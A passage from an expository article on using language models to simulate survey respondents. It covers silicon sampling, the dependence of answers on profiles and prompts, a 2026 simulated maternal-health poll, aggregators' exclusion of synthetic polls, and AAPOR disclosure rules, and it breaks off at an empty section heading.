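# Recording profiles and prompting for opposing opinions in language-model simulations

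## How a language model is made to answer as a particular person

Researchers simulate people's opinions by describing a person to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and then asking it survey questions. Social scientists use the method to try out questionnaires and hypotheses cheaply. Companies and policy groups also use it, and some of the results have reached the public as polls. The answers depend heavily on the description of the person and the model's other instructions, but readers often don't see either.

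Researchers can record everything that went into a model's answer, or they can deliberately change the description of the person and see which opposing opinions the model gives. Both practices are useful on contested questions, such as whether people can control climate change, and both depend on how a language model produces text.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This conditional distribution is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which gave this field much of its vocabulary, gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is a likely next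 word and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" more likely than "home".

Conditioning means placing text before a question to influence the model's answer. A description of a person changes the probabilities of what comes next, just as the word "eat" does. The model learned these probabilities from an enormous body of writing, in which what people say about taxes or religion is correlated with what they say about themselves. After a passage in which the speaker is a retired farmer who attends church, continuations that resemble the writing of such speakers become more probable.

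Describing a person to the model does not change the model itself, and the description affects its answers only while it remains in the text being processed. Every model has a maximum length for that text. Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* that earlier words drop out once a conversation exceeds the limit, and the user may not notice. A very long simulated interview could therefore lose a description given at the start.

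### What an answer depends on

A simulated answer can be written as a draw from a probability distribution:

answer ~ p(answer | question, profile, instructions, model version, settings)

The question includes its exact wording, the answer options and their order. The profile, or conditioning profile, is the set of variables describing the simulated person (such as age, party and beliefs) and the wording that states them to the model. The definition includes the wording because it can change the person being simulated. For example, in one of their studies Argyle and colleagues replaced every age from 40 to 60 with the word "old", and a 41-year-old may not answer as an old person would.

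Instructions are everything else the researcher tells the model, such as to stay in character or to reply with one letter. Researchers often put them in a system message, a block of text that comes before the conversation. The model version is the exact release. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) treats variation between models and versions as part of the central methodological problem of such research, because it can change the statistical results computed from the answers. Settings control how the software picks tokens. The most important is temperature, which affects how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

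*Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of simulated cultural tastes, used GPT-4.1 (14 April 2025 release), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19 February 2025 release) and DeepSeek R1, all at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 2,500 output tokens. The identifier for the DeepSeek model, "deepseek-reasoner", has no date, so the same code could call a different model a year later.

In an invented example, a model must answer yes or no to whether a town should close its main street to cars on Saturdays. Given the profile "I am 67 and I own a hardware shop on the main street", it assigns "yes" a probability of 0.15. Given "I am 23, I rent a flat in the centre and I have no car", it assigns "yes" 0.85. Everything else is the same, so the profile accounts for the whole difference. A researcher who used the two profiles equally often would report 50% support, and one who used nine shopkeepers for every renter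 would report 22%, but neither figure would measure the town's opinion.

Running one profile a hundred times on a current chat model is usually not equivalent to polling a hundred people of that kind. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 pairings of profile and question, 50 times each. In 57% of the pairings, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. They attribute much of this to instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, which concentrates nearly all the probability on one answer. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because in some of their tests it would have had to be about 17, and the maximum available is 2.

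A more recent model behaved similarly. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same likelihood judgment across 30 samples, even though each sample used a different description of a person. The formula still holds in such cases, but the distribution is so narrow that taking more samples adds very little.

### Silicon samples and algorithmic fidelity

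The practice took its present form with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues took real respondents from American surveys and wrote a short first-person backstory for each, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white." They then had the model continue the text. They proposed the answers generated from many such profiles as a substitute for those of human respondents, and called them a silicon sample.

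Silicon sampling takes its backstories from a nationally representative survey to correct the mix of speakers that a model imitates. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the overall distribution of votes, P(V), is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backstories. Without a supplied backstory, a model uses its own P(B), which is skewed towards people who write on the internet. Silicon sampling replaces this with the survey's P(B). The correction works only if the model gets P(V | B) right, meaning that it votes as people with that backstory do.

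Algorithmic fidelity is how closely a conditioned model reproduces the pattern of answers given by the human group it imitates. Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for it.

- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test").
- Readers can infer the profile from the answer (backward continuity).
- The answer follows from the profile in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
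- The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data (pattern correspondence).

They set no numerical threshold for any of these and asked instead for repeated support across different data sources, measures and groups.

The first test used a survey in which people had listed four words to describe each American party. GPT-3 produced matching lists for 2,107 simulated respondents, and 2,873 paid evaluators judged the lists without knowing which were human. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human-written. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

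For the main result, the researchers used up to ten variables about each respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They measured the probability GPT-3 gave each candidate's name after the words "In 2016, I voted for", and did the same for 2012 and 2020. They counted any probability above 0.5 as a vote. GPT-3's choice matched the respondent's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. The tetrachoric correlation, a measure for two yes-or-no variables on which 1 is perfect, was 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for the same years.

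These numbers are impressive for a first attempt with an untuned template, but the backstory included party identification, and a strong Republican's vote is easy to guess. Agreement for strong partisans was 97% in all three years. For pure independents in 2020 it was 53%, little better than chance, with a correlation of 0.02. When the researchers removed elements of the backstory one or two at a time, they found that party predicted the vote better than ideology did, though no single element accounted for all of the accuracy. A longer profile was not always better, since including the respondent's state or interest in politics made the predictions slightly worse.

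A third study covered more than votes. The model received eleven of a respondent's survey answers and had to supply the twelfth, for each question in turn. The strengths of association between pairs of answers were close to those in the human data, with an average difference of −0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is better evidence of fidelity than the vote totals, because a model can't reproduce the whole pattern of weak and strong associations from a party label alone.

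These results don't justify using the method for other subjects. Amirova and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate interviews with heart failure patients about exercise. The main themes resembled those of the real interviews, but the structure and tone differed so much that the researchers judged the model's fidelity insufficient. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), who include several of the original team, similarly warn that success on one task does not carry over to another, even a closely related one. They ask researchers to validate the model in every study that uses it.

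### Many perspectives in one model

If a profile can make the same model answer as a Republican or a Democrat, it makes little sense to ask what the model itself believes. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) proposed more generally that a model holds many perspectives at once, one of which the context selects, rather than having stable values as an individual would. Every prompt selects a perspective, even if nobody intended the prompt to describe a person.

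To test this, they gave a March 2023 version of ChatGPT standard psychological questionnaires on personal values and cultural values. An appendix covers a third questionnaire, on personality. Before the questions they placed text unrelated to values, such as a conversation about chess or grammar, or an encyclopedia paragraph on jazz or heavy metal. In another variant they wrote the question as code. They asked each question separately, with the answer options in 50 different orders, and always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain the results. The topic of conversation and the text format each shifted every personal and cultural value they measured. For example, the score for benevolence was lower when the question was written in C++ than when it was asked in a chat. The music paragraphs shifted all but three of the values.

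Kovač and colleagues also compared these shifts with changes in people. The largest human change they found, in studies that included eight years of early adulthood, was 0.53 standard deviations, while the largest in the model was 5.86. The comparison is rough because the human standard deviation comes from differences between people and the model's comes from reshuffling the answer options, and a small standard deviation inflates the figure. The finding that the model shifted more than people did is still convincing.

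To measure deliberate shifts, the researchers told each of 16 models to answer as someone who attaches great importance to certain values. They defined controllability as the model's average score on those values minus its average on all the others, with each value scored from 0 to 1. The best model reached 0.68 for personal values, but no model got far above 0.25 for cultural ones, and several older models stayed near zero. Because the prompt named the target values, a high score means that the model follows such an instruction, but not that its answers resemble those of real people who hold the values.

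### The default answer, the range of opinions and the population

Much of the confusion about simulated opinion comes from failing to distinguish a model's default answer, its range of opinions, and the distribution of opinion in a population. The default answer is the model's output when the prompt contains the question but no profile. The range is the set of positions the model can be prompted to produce. The distribution is the share of real people in the population who hold each position.

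A language model's default answer is closer to the answer of one character than to a neutral or average answer. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played up to 275 roles. The default Assistant sat almost at one end of the main dimension along which the roles differed. This finding concerns character rather than opinions, but it does not support the idea that the default is a midpoint.

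*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines two relevant properties. A model is steerably pluralistic if, given an attribute such as a political outlook, it produces an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. It is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a particular population is. A model could have the first property without the second if it voiced every view on request but gave answers in proportions far from the population's.

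*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) put questions on environmental and climate policy to a model, giving it progressively less information about the simulated person, and compared the answers with those from a human survey. The figures are the percentage choosing option A.

| Question | No profile | "Korean citizen" only | Demographics only | Full profile | Human survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
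| Environmental priority | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 68 |
| Environmental means | 18 | 16 | 38 | 43 | 54 |
| Climate strategy | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Climate technology | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |

On climate strategy, the model almost always opposed option A by default and almost always supported it when given full profiles, so it can produce both positions. Neither result is close to the 70% of people who chose A, and adding detail to the demographic profiles moved the result further away. A reader who saw only the 97% would conclude that the public was nearly unanimous.

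Even if simulated respondents match the human percentages on each question, they may not combine their answers across a questionnaire as real respondents do. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested six models for this. Under the main settings, all six did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer independently from the human percentages.

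Researchers can also estimate a population's answers without simulating individuals, by asking the model directly what share of people would choose each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses the word "emulation" for the other approach, adding up individual simulated answers. When Jang and colleagues asked for the shares directly instead, the distance from real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. They add that nobody can check the accuracy of such an estimate in advance for a population that has never been surveyed.

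A simulation record matters most when researchers make claims about a population. The record is the saved account of how an output was made, including the model version, the profiles, and the raw answers. To judge whether "97% support" reflects the views of Koreans, a reader has to know which profiles the researchers used, in what proportions, and which human survey they compared the answers with. Keeping a record does not make the estimate itself more accurate.

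To find the range of opinions a model can express, researchers need counterfactual prompts, which are copies of a prompt with one element changed to see how the answer differs. Each new position that appears is one the model can express, and the changed element shows what brought it out. But if nine out of ten altered prompts produce the view that people cannot stop climate change, that count reflects which changes the researcher chose to make.

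## The 2026 maternal-health "poll" that had no respondents

In March 2026 Heartland Forward, a policy nonprofit in Bentonville, Arkansas, published research on maternal health that used a silicon sample, meaning survey respondents simulated with language models. It had commissioned the research from Aaru, a start-up that runs such simulations, and no American had answered the questions. Its press release of 19 March, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), announced that Americans were united on the issue and that 88% of them saw maternal mortality, meaning deaths from pregnancy and childbirth, as a serious problem. Heartland Forward called the exercise a poll, and the news site Axios twice reported findings from it as facts about the public.

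### How a simulation became news

The release accompanied a campaign to halve the American maternal mortality rate within five years. Heartland Forward argued that the public was ready to act but poorly informed. As evidence, it reported that 88% saw a serious problem but only 43.6% understood that the United States has a higher maternal mortality rate than comparable countries. The second figure comes from Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a topline sheet that summarizes the main percentages. The sheet also reported 78.8% support for more federal funding and 79.2% for paid maternity leave from employers.

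Heartland Forward did disclose the simulation, but in places few readers reach. A note near the end of the release describes "a large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", with extra respondents in nine Southern states. A paragraph about Aaru in the topline sheet says the company works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data".

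Elsewhere, both documents use ordinary polling language. According to the sheet, nearly 60% of respondents "report" that they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated respondents have no pregnancies or relatives, so the figure must be either a prediction of what people would report or a detail that Aaru wrote into the profiles. Neither document makes clear which.

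Axios ran its story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), on the day of the release. It was mainly an interview with the founder of Heartland Forward's centre for maternal and child health, and it cited Aaru for the finding that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". In *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, an essay for The New York Times, Weatherby and Recht pointed out that the original text gave no hint that these people were simulated. Axios then described Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change, but kept the words "a majority of people".

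The topline sheet puts that majority at 52.6% for trust in physicians and 52.1% for trust in nurses, so an error of three points would remove it. The sheet also treats doctors and nurses as "messengers" on maternal health, and trusting them in that role is different from trusting your own doctor. Neither document includes the question Aaru asked, so readers can't tell which kind of trust it measured.

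Twelve days after the first story, Axios reported in *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue. The article attributed the number to Heartland Forward and mentioned neither Aaru nor simulation. Heartland Forward's website still had the same method note in August (Heartland Forward, 2026).

### What a reader could not check

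A simulation record would have let readers see what produced the 88%. The release and the topline sheet together supply very little of one.

| Part of the record | What Heartland Forward published |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Nothing |
| Profile variables | "Real demographic and behavioral data", with no list |
| Instructions and prompts | Nothing |
| Question wording and answer options | Nothing |
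| Number of simulated respondents | "Thousands" |
| Date and number of runs | Nothing beyond the date of publication |
| Weighting | Mention of oversamples in nine Southern states |
| Raw answers | Nothing beyond selected percentages |
| Comparison with human answers | An assurance that Aaru's data is "exceptionally accurate" |

Some of these gaps would matter in a poll of real people too, and the disclosure code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) covers several of them. Without the answer options, for instance, a reader can't tell what "serious" means. The sheet refers to people who are "extremely concerned" and to places where concern is "extremely serious", so the 88% probably combines two or more points on a scale, but these could be the top two of four or the top three of five.

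Even the description of the groups is unclear. In its release, Heartland Forward describes fifteen "audience segments" defined by geography, race, gender, insurance status and education, but in its topline sheet it reports that support held up in "all 15 geographies tested". If most of the fifteen groups were defined by race or education, the claim about geography is wrong.

The missing model, profiles and prompts are specific to simulation and could change the result a great deal. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* cites work by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, who found that a few decisions by the researcher can dramatically change how well a silicon sample matches human data.

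Heartland Forward had been more open about its 2024 poll on attitudes to AI, also by Aaru. It wrote of "AI-generated respondents", said there were at least 500 per state, dated the underlying data to 27 June 2024 and explained that Aaru had exposed the simulated people to recent news and social media. It also promised "hyper-accurate results free from human bias". Even then, news coverage "glossed over" the method, according to Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024).

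For the 2025 edition, Heartland Forward wrote that the poll "surveyed 2,000 respondents" and left readers to infer from a note about Aaru's business that the respondents were simulated. It also reported that more than 71% of respondents thought employers should offer training in AI tools, up from 56% ten months before. But the first poll covered nine states and the second covered twenty, and Aaru may have changed its model, its profiles or its news feed in between. Any of these changes could produce a 15-point rise even if real opinion had not changed. A trend in simulated opinion means little unless the researchers keep records of both runs and show that only the date changed.

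### Why poll aggregators exclude simulated respondents

Aggregators combine many polls into an average or a forecast, so they need a rule for what counts as a poll. The maternal-health release prompted one aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, to publish such a rule. It announced in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it would exclude any survey with AI-generated respondents, including those that mix real and simulated people.

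FiftyPlusOne's reasoning is based partly on the purpose of polls, which measure opinion by asking people and, in a democracy, also give them a way to be heard. A simulation predicts what people would say. FiftyPlusOne accepts that such predictions may be useful and close to the truth, but it does not count them as measurements.

Its statistical argument is that generating 50,000 simulated respondents in place of 500 adds no information about the public, because all of them come from the same model. The reason is visible if the result is split into parts:

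simulated percentage = true percentage + model error + sampling noise

A larger sample reduces only the noise. For a result of 88%, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 2 points with 1,000 respondents and 0.3 points with 50,000. But if the model overstates concern by 7 points, the result from the larger sample will still be 7 points too high, and the tiny margin will make it look more trustworthy. Surveys of real people also have errors that don't shrink as the sample grows, caused by who agrees to take part and how the pollster words the questions, but each new interview gives the pollster new information.

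FiftyPlusOne's other statistical concern is that simulations share their mistakes. Averaging works because different pollsters err in partly different directions. Suppose that each of k polls has an error with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two polls have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has standard deviation

σ × √(1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ)

If ten hypothetical polls are each typically off by 4 points, their average is off by about 1.3 points when their errors are independent and about 3.6 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With correlation that high, adding more polls hardly helps. Errors in simulated polls are likely to be highly correlated because the simulations draw on overlapping text, demographic assumptions and old polls. If pollsters mix simulated answers into new polls and developers train models on those polls, the errors feed back into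 the training data.

Real polls also share errors, as when most of them underestimate the same candidate, so the difference is one of degree, though some evidence suggests it is large. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, a February 2026 paper cited by FiftyPlusOne, compared daily answers from several models with polls from the 2024 election campaign. Every model overpredicted Kamala Harris's favourability, so averaging the models would not have removed the error.

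Errors vary a lot in size between models. The pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight compared simulated answers with real ones on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would support for Congress. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports that the models missed by 4 to 23 percentage points overall, and by about 8 points on average within the main demographic groups. Among Black respondents, the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points for some estimates. These were general-purpose models, and Aaru's system may do better.

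Nate Silver, who runs a rival forecasting site, also argued in a comment on Silver Bulletin's April 2026 article *AI polls are fake polls* that original data becomes more valuable by comparison as AI makes it cheaper to infer opinions from existing data. A model can make a reasonable guess about young Black men who voted for Trump, a group that pollsters find hard to reach, but someone has to talk to them to find out if their opinions shift.

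Aaru's answer to this is to feed its simulated voters the news that people like them would see. Semafor reported that after a gunman shot Trump in July 2024, a large share of the simulated voters switched to supporting him, and many switched back as more details emerged. These shifts are a prediction of how real voters respond to news. The prediction may be accurate, but only interviews or votes could confirm it. That is a problem for a group like Heartland Forward, which hopes its campaign will raise awareness and will eventually want to know whether it has.

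The same Silver Bulletin article describes a poll in which the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI respondents to 373 real ones, so 23% of the sample was simulated. Silver Bulletin did not consider the poll fit for its averages, and even the co-founder of Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences, did not defend the method.

The Pew Research Center has tested simulated respondents but does not report results from them. Its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, explains in a Pew *Q&A* that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. The last tendency is a particular worry for the maternal-health results, because Heartland Forward's main political message was that "policy consensus runs deeper than expected". A model that understates disagreement would produce that finding whether or not it was true.

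The consensus may well be real. The same campaign later commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters, which Kellyanne Conway's firm KAConsulting carried out between 12 and 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% of voters said that maternal health in America needs to improve, and 13 of 15 policy proposals had the support of at least 80%. Axios printed the dates, the sample size and a margin of error of 3 points. The survey shows that the campaign could have asked real people, but it doesn't validate the simulation, because its questions and population were different and the published results have no counterpart to the 88% or the 43.6%.

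### What Aaru and other defenders reply

Aaru's founders argue that asking people is unreliable. "People lie," the company's president, Ned Koh, told Fortune, citing how much people say they drink. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Aaru trains its system on what people do, such as purchases and votes, to avoid the biases of survey answers. Koh tells prospective clients not to trust the model. They test it by giving Aaru an old survey, which the company reruns without seeing the original results. This is a sensible way to sell a forecasting tool, but readers of a press release don't see the results of that test.

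Aaru's main published validation is a test of this kind. In August 2025 EY, an accounting and consulting firm, asked Aaru to recreate a survey of 3,600 affluent investors in more than 30 markets. The simulation took a day, compared with six months for the original survey. Aaru reports a median Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the survey across 53 single-choice questions, and an average difference of 7.1 percentage points per question.

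Spearman correlation compares the order of the results and ignores the distances between them. Suppose a survey splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options and a simulation splits 70, 15, 10 and 5%. The order is identical, so the correlation is 1, even though the simulation shows a large majority where the survey found none. When EY advertises "90% correlation", a reader could take it to mean that the simulation was 90% accurate. The 7.1-point error is more informative. If the simulation overstated trust in physicians by that much, the 52.6% who trusted them would really be 45.5%, though there is no way of knowing whether the error for maternal health was larger or smaller.

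Aaru puts most emphasis on a question where the simulation and the survey disagreed. In the survey, 82% of investors said they would keep their parents' financial adviser after inheriting. Aaru's simulation gave 43%, and industry studies put the share who actually do so at 20–30%. The simulation was much closer to real behaviour, which is impressive if it holds up. But it was still at least 13 points too high, and the industry figures already existed when Aaru ran the test. Silver Bulletin thought the report on the project read "more like an ad" and noted that the project made no predictions in advance. EY is Aaru's partner, so it was not a disinterested judge.

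A deeper problem with using this result to defend the maternal-health poll is that it concerns behaviour rather than opinion. Researchers can observe whether heirs keep an adviser, but no purchase or vote directly records whether people consider maternal mortality a serious problem. The only way to test the 88% is to ask people, which Aaru says is unreliable.

Elections do give Aaru outcomes to predict. The company told Semafor that its simulation of a 2024 Democratic primary in New York came within 371 votes of the result, and Koh has claimed an error of under 2,000 votes for the city's mayoral primary. A forecast made public before the vote was less accurate. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) reported that Aaru favoured Trump in Arizona, North Carolina and Georgia, and Harris in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but Trump went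 on to win all seven states.

Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink replied that the race had been a coin flip and that "we're within the margin of error" (Mendoza, 2024, *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*). The first point is fair, since Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance on 2 November and Silver Bulletin's forecast that day gave her 48.2%. The second misuses "margin of error", a term that describes random samples of people. Neither point supports Fink's further claim that simulation is "still more accurate" than polling.

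Ben Warner, the co-founder of Electric Twin, made a more modest case to Silver Bulletin. He said that polls and simulations are different tools, and that academic failures show only that the academics' methods don't work. Electric Twin asks several models with several prompts and averages their predictions. Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which this approach reproduced survey results more accurately than a method from a recent paper. A company with more data and money could plausibly outperform a simple prompt, but outsiders cannot evaluate its method without seeing it. Qualtrics, a survey company that sells its own simulated respondents, concedes in Greenbook's *Testing Synthetic Data Against Academic Benchmarks* that for most such products, the industry has no tests against academic benchmarks to examine.

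Aaru now describes its own limits more candidly than Heartland Forward's topline sheet did. The sheet says simulation escapes the bias and respondent fatigue that affect ordinary polls. Aaru's *How a simulation works* says that gaps in coverage and bias "remain part of the model's limits" and carry over into the report each client receives. Aaru also promises to set criteria for accuracy before interpreting the results. If it followed this procedure for Heartland Forward, it holds much of the missing record. Publishing that record would answer some of the critics and show how a system tested on investors performs on public policy questions, where accuracy can vary by subject, as it does for climate opinion.

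### Whether disclosure raises trust

Readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether it came from interviews, a simulation or someone's imagination. In August 2026 a previously unknown firm, Median Strategies, admitted that it had faked polls in two prominent races, including one that put a candidate for governor of Wisconsin 23 points ahead. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Axios, 2026) reports that commentators had already absorbed the numbers. Experiments suggest that disclosure, the obvious remedy, frequently reduces trust, although organisations often recommend it as a way to build trust.

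Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested how admitting to using AI at work affects trust. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, and consistently found that participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. The tasks ranged from communications and analytics to art, and participants judged supervisors, subordinates and professors, among others. The loss of trust persisted when the researchers worded the disclosure differently, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to participants seeing the use of AI as a less legitimate way to do the job.

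Concealing the use of AI carries a larger risk than disclosing it. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, a summary by researchers of their own work, reports that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user discloses it. An organisation like Heartland Forward therefore has a reason to disclose fully, but it may also be tempted to use a phrase such as "simulation-based polling methodology", which it could later defend as accurate even though most readers would miss what it meant.

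None of these experiments involved a simulated poll, so the size of the penalty for simulated polls is unknown. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note that there is also little evidence on how much detail a disclosure should contain. A short label and a full simulation record might have quite different effects.

A fall in trust is only a problem if the trust was warranted. Someone who believed that 88% of Americans had expressed concern, and then learned that Aaru had simulated the respondents, should become less confident. Disclosure is meant to let readers match their confidence to the evidence. Trust can also rise without good reason, as a British experiment shows.

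Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, used questions and answers from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other public figures respond to an audience. They had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate 112 of the speakers and answer the same questions, using the first paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article as the profile. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the resulting 520 pairs of real and generated answers without knowing that any came from a model.

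Participants who saw one answer at a time rated the generated answers as more authentic than the real ones, meaning more likely to have come from the named person. The effect size was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that one side always wins. The effect was larger for relevance (0.82) and coherence (0.84). When participants saw both answers side by side, the advantage in authenticity shrank to 0.28. They gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong speaker, so they were not simply accepting everything.

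Participants judged about half of the generated answers to be dissimilar in content from the real ones. The researchers examined 50 of those and found that in 13 the model had taken a different position from the speaker, which implies that it did so in roughly 13% of all the answers. Authenticity ratings had almost no relationship with whether the content matched (a correlation of −0.16), so finding a simulated respondent believable is not evidence that its answers match a real person's.

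The researchers then revealed which answers the model had written. More than 90% of participants kept their opinions about AI in public debate. Those who changed their minds tended to become more favourable to its use but also to see more need for regulation. This small group's trust rose after disclosure because the answers had been good to read, even though some answers misstated the speaker's position. Over 85% of all participants wanted any use of AI in debates to be explicit and wanted to know how the system had been developed. Here, knowing that the profile was one paragraph of biography would have given them reason to doubt that it could determine a speaker's view on a particular question.

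Simulated opinions can also be useful to people who know they are simulated. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested this at a three-day assembly in which 19 students drew up recommendations for a greener campus. The students had volunteered and most already cared about the subject, so other views were scarce. The researchers built a tool that transcribed the discussion and had GPT-4o invent three absent people affected by the topic, such as a local shop owner or a member of the university's maintenance staff. The students picked one, read that person's objections and discussed whether to take them into account.

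In a survey afterwards, the students rated the tool 6.16 on average for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, apparently on a seven-point scale. Their reported empathy towards people with different views on sustainability rose from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after the session. There was no control group, and the students had also spent the day talking to one another, so the tool may not have caused the rise. But they did ask a panel of experts about some of the concerns it raised, including how small businesses could afford sustainable practices.

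These students could judge from the content of the shop owner's objection whether it was worth considering, without having to believe that he or she represented shop owners in general. One of them still worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The researchers share this concern and acknowledge that they did not ask any real business owners or staff whether the simulated ones represented their views.

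Fulay and Roy printed the model's name and all of their prompts, so readers can trace features of the output to their causes. The simulated people disagreed with the students partly because the prompt required at least one simulated person to have little interest in sustainability. Fulay and Roy also instructed the model not to be "overly polite or positive". Most of the questions the tool suggested for the panel never reached the experts. The students' main complaint was that these questions were too general, and the prompt for writing them included the instruction "Keep the questions relatively general".

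## What a record of a simulation should contain

In June 2026, three months after Heartland Forward announced its simulated poll, AAPOR's members amended its code of ethics to cover simulated respondents. AAPOR expects all pollsters to follow the code, whether or not they are members. Researchers who build simulations have proposed far more detailed formats for recording them. These formats differ most from AAPOR's rules on the profile and the prompts, which AAPOR's guidance allows pollsters to summarise but the strictest formats require word for word.

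### AAPOR's code and task force report

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) reserves "poll", "survey" and similar words for data that come primarily from people. Simulated respondents do not count as research participants, and anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion must identify them as AI-generated. Researchers may mix them with real respondents if the description makes clear that not all were human, but FiftyPlusOne excludes mixed samples.

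Researchers must publish, along with their results, the task the AI performed, the steps at which a person checked its output, the dates, the number of human responses and a statement of limitations that covers any AI tools. They must also describe how any simulated responses were generated. The code covers this requirement in one sentence and sets no minimum level of detail. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* repeats the sentence without adding to it.

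Another part of the code may require more. Pollsters have to give the exact wording of their questions, any preceding context likely to influence the answers, and any instructions to chatbots. The drafters probably meant the chatbot requirement for AI interviewers. But a conditioning profile is also preceding context likely to influence the answers, so read literally, the code would require pollsters to publish it in full. AAPOR may clarify this soon. It used to review the code every five years but will now do so more often to keep pace with AI, according to its *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026).

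In May 2026, a task force of 13 researchers commissioned by AAPOR published more detailed guidance. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) divides disclosures into two levels. The required level covers the AI's task, a short description of its role, any human oversight or validation, and the number of human respondents. The "enhanced" level covers most of what this field would call a simulation record: the model's name and version, settings such as temperature, the prompts, the system instructions, any fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and the code. The task force urges journals to insist on the enhanced disclosures, but a pollster can meet the minimum standard without them. Even at the enhanced level, researchers who can't share their exact prompts may give "high-level, plausibly abstracted descriptions".

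The task force reasons that most readers want to understand where a result might be biased, and that only some, mainly academics, want to reproduce it. This reasoning is sensible when AI transcribes interviews or sorts open-ended answers, because the data still come from people. When AI is the respondent, readers need the profiles even to judge the bias. In the earlier example about closing a main street to cars, changing the ratio of shopkeepers to renters more than halved the support, yet "residents of varied ages and occupations" would fairly summarize both sets of profiles.

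Rothschild and colleagues also advise against reporting how many AI respondents a study used. The number is ambiguous, because it depends on details such as how the software groups and retries requests, and a larger number does not mean better data. Yet the task force's own model statement for a simulated study begins with the fact that the results "are based on 500 synthetic responses". Many readers will take this number for a sample size, because it appears where a poll would give one.

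The rest of the statement is better. It gives the date, lists the characteristics the responses were supposed to represent, warns that the prompts may have introduced bias, and explains that nobody can calculate a margin of error from synthetic responses. It leaves out the model, the version and the prompts, as the required level permits. A count does belong in a fuller record, where the task force's list of settings includes the number of times the researchers ran each prompt.

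### Two research formats compared

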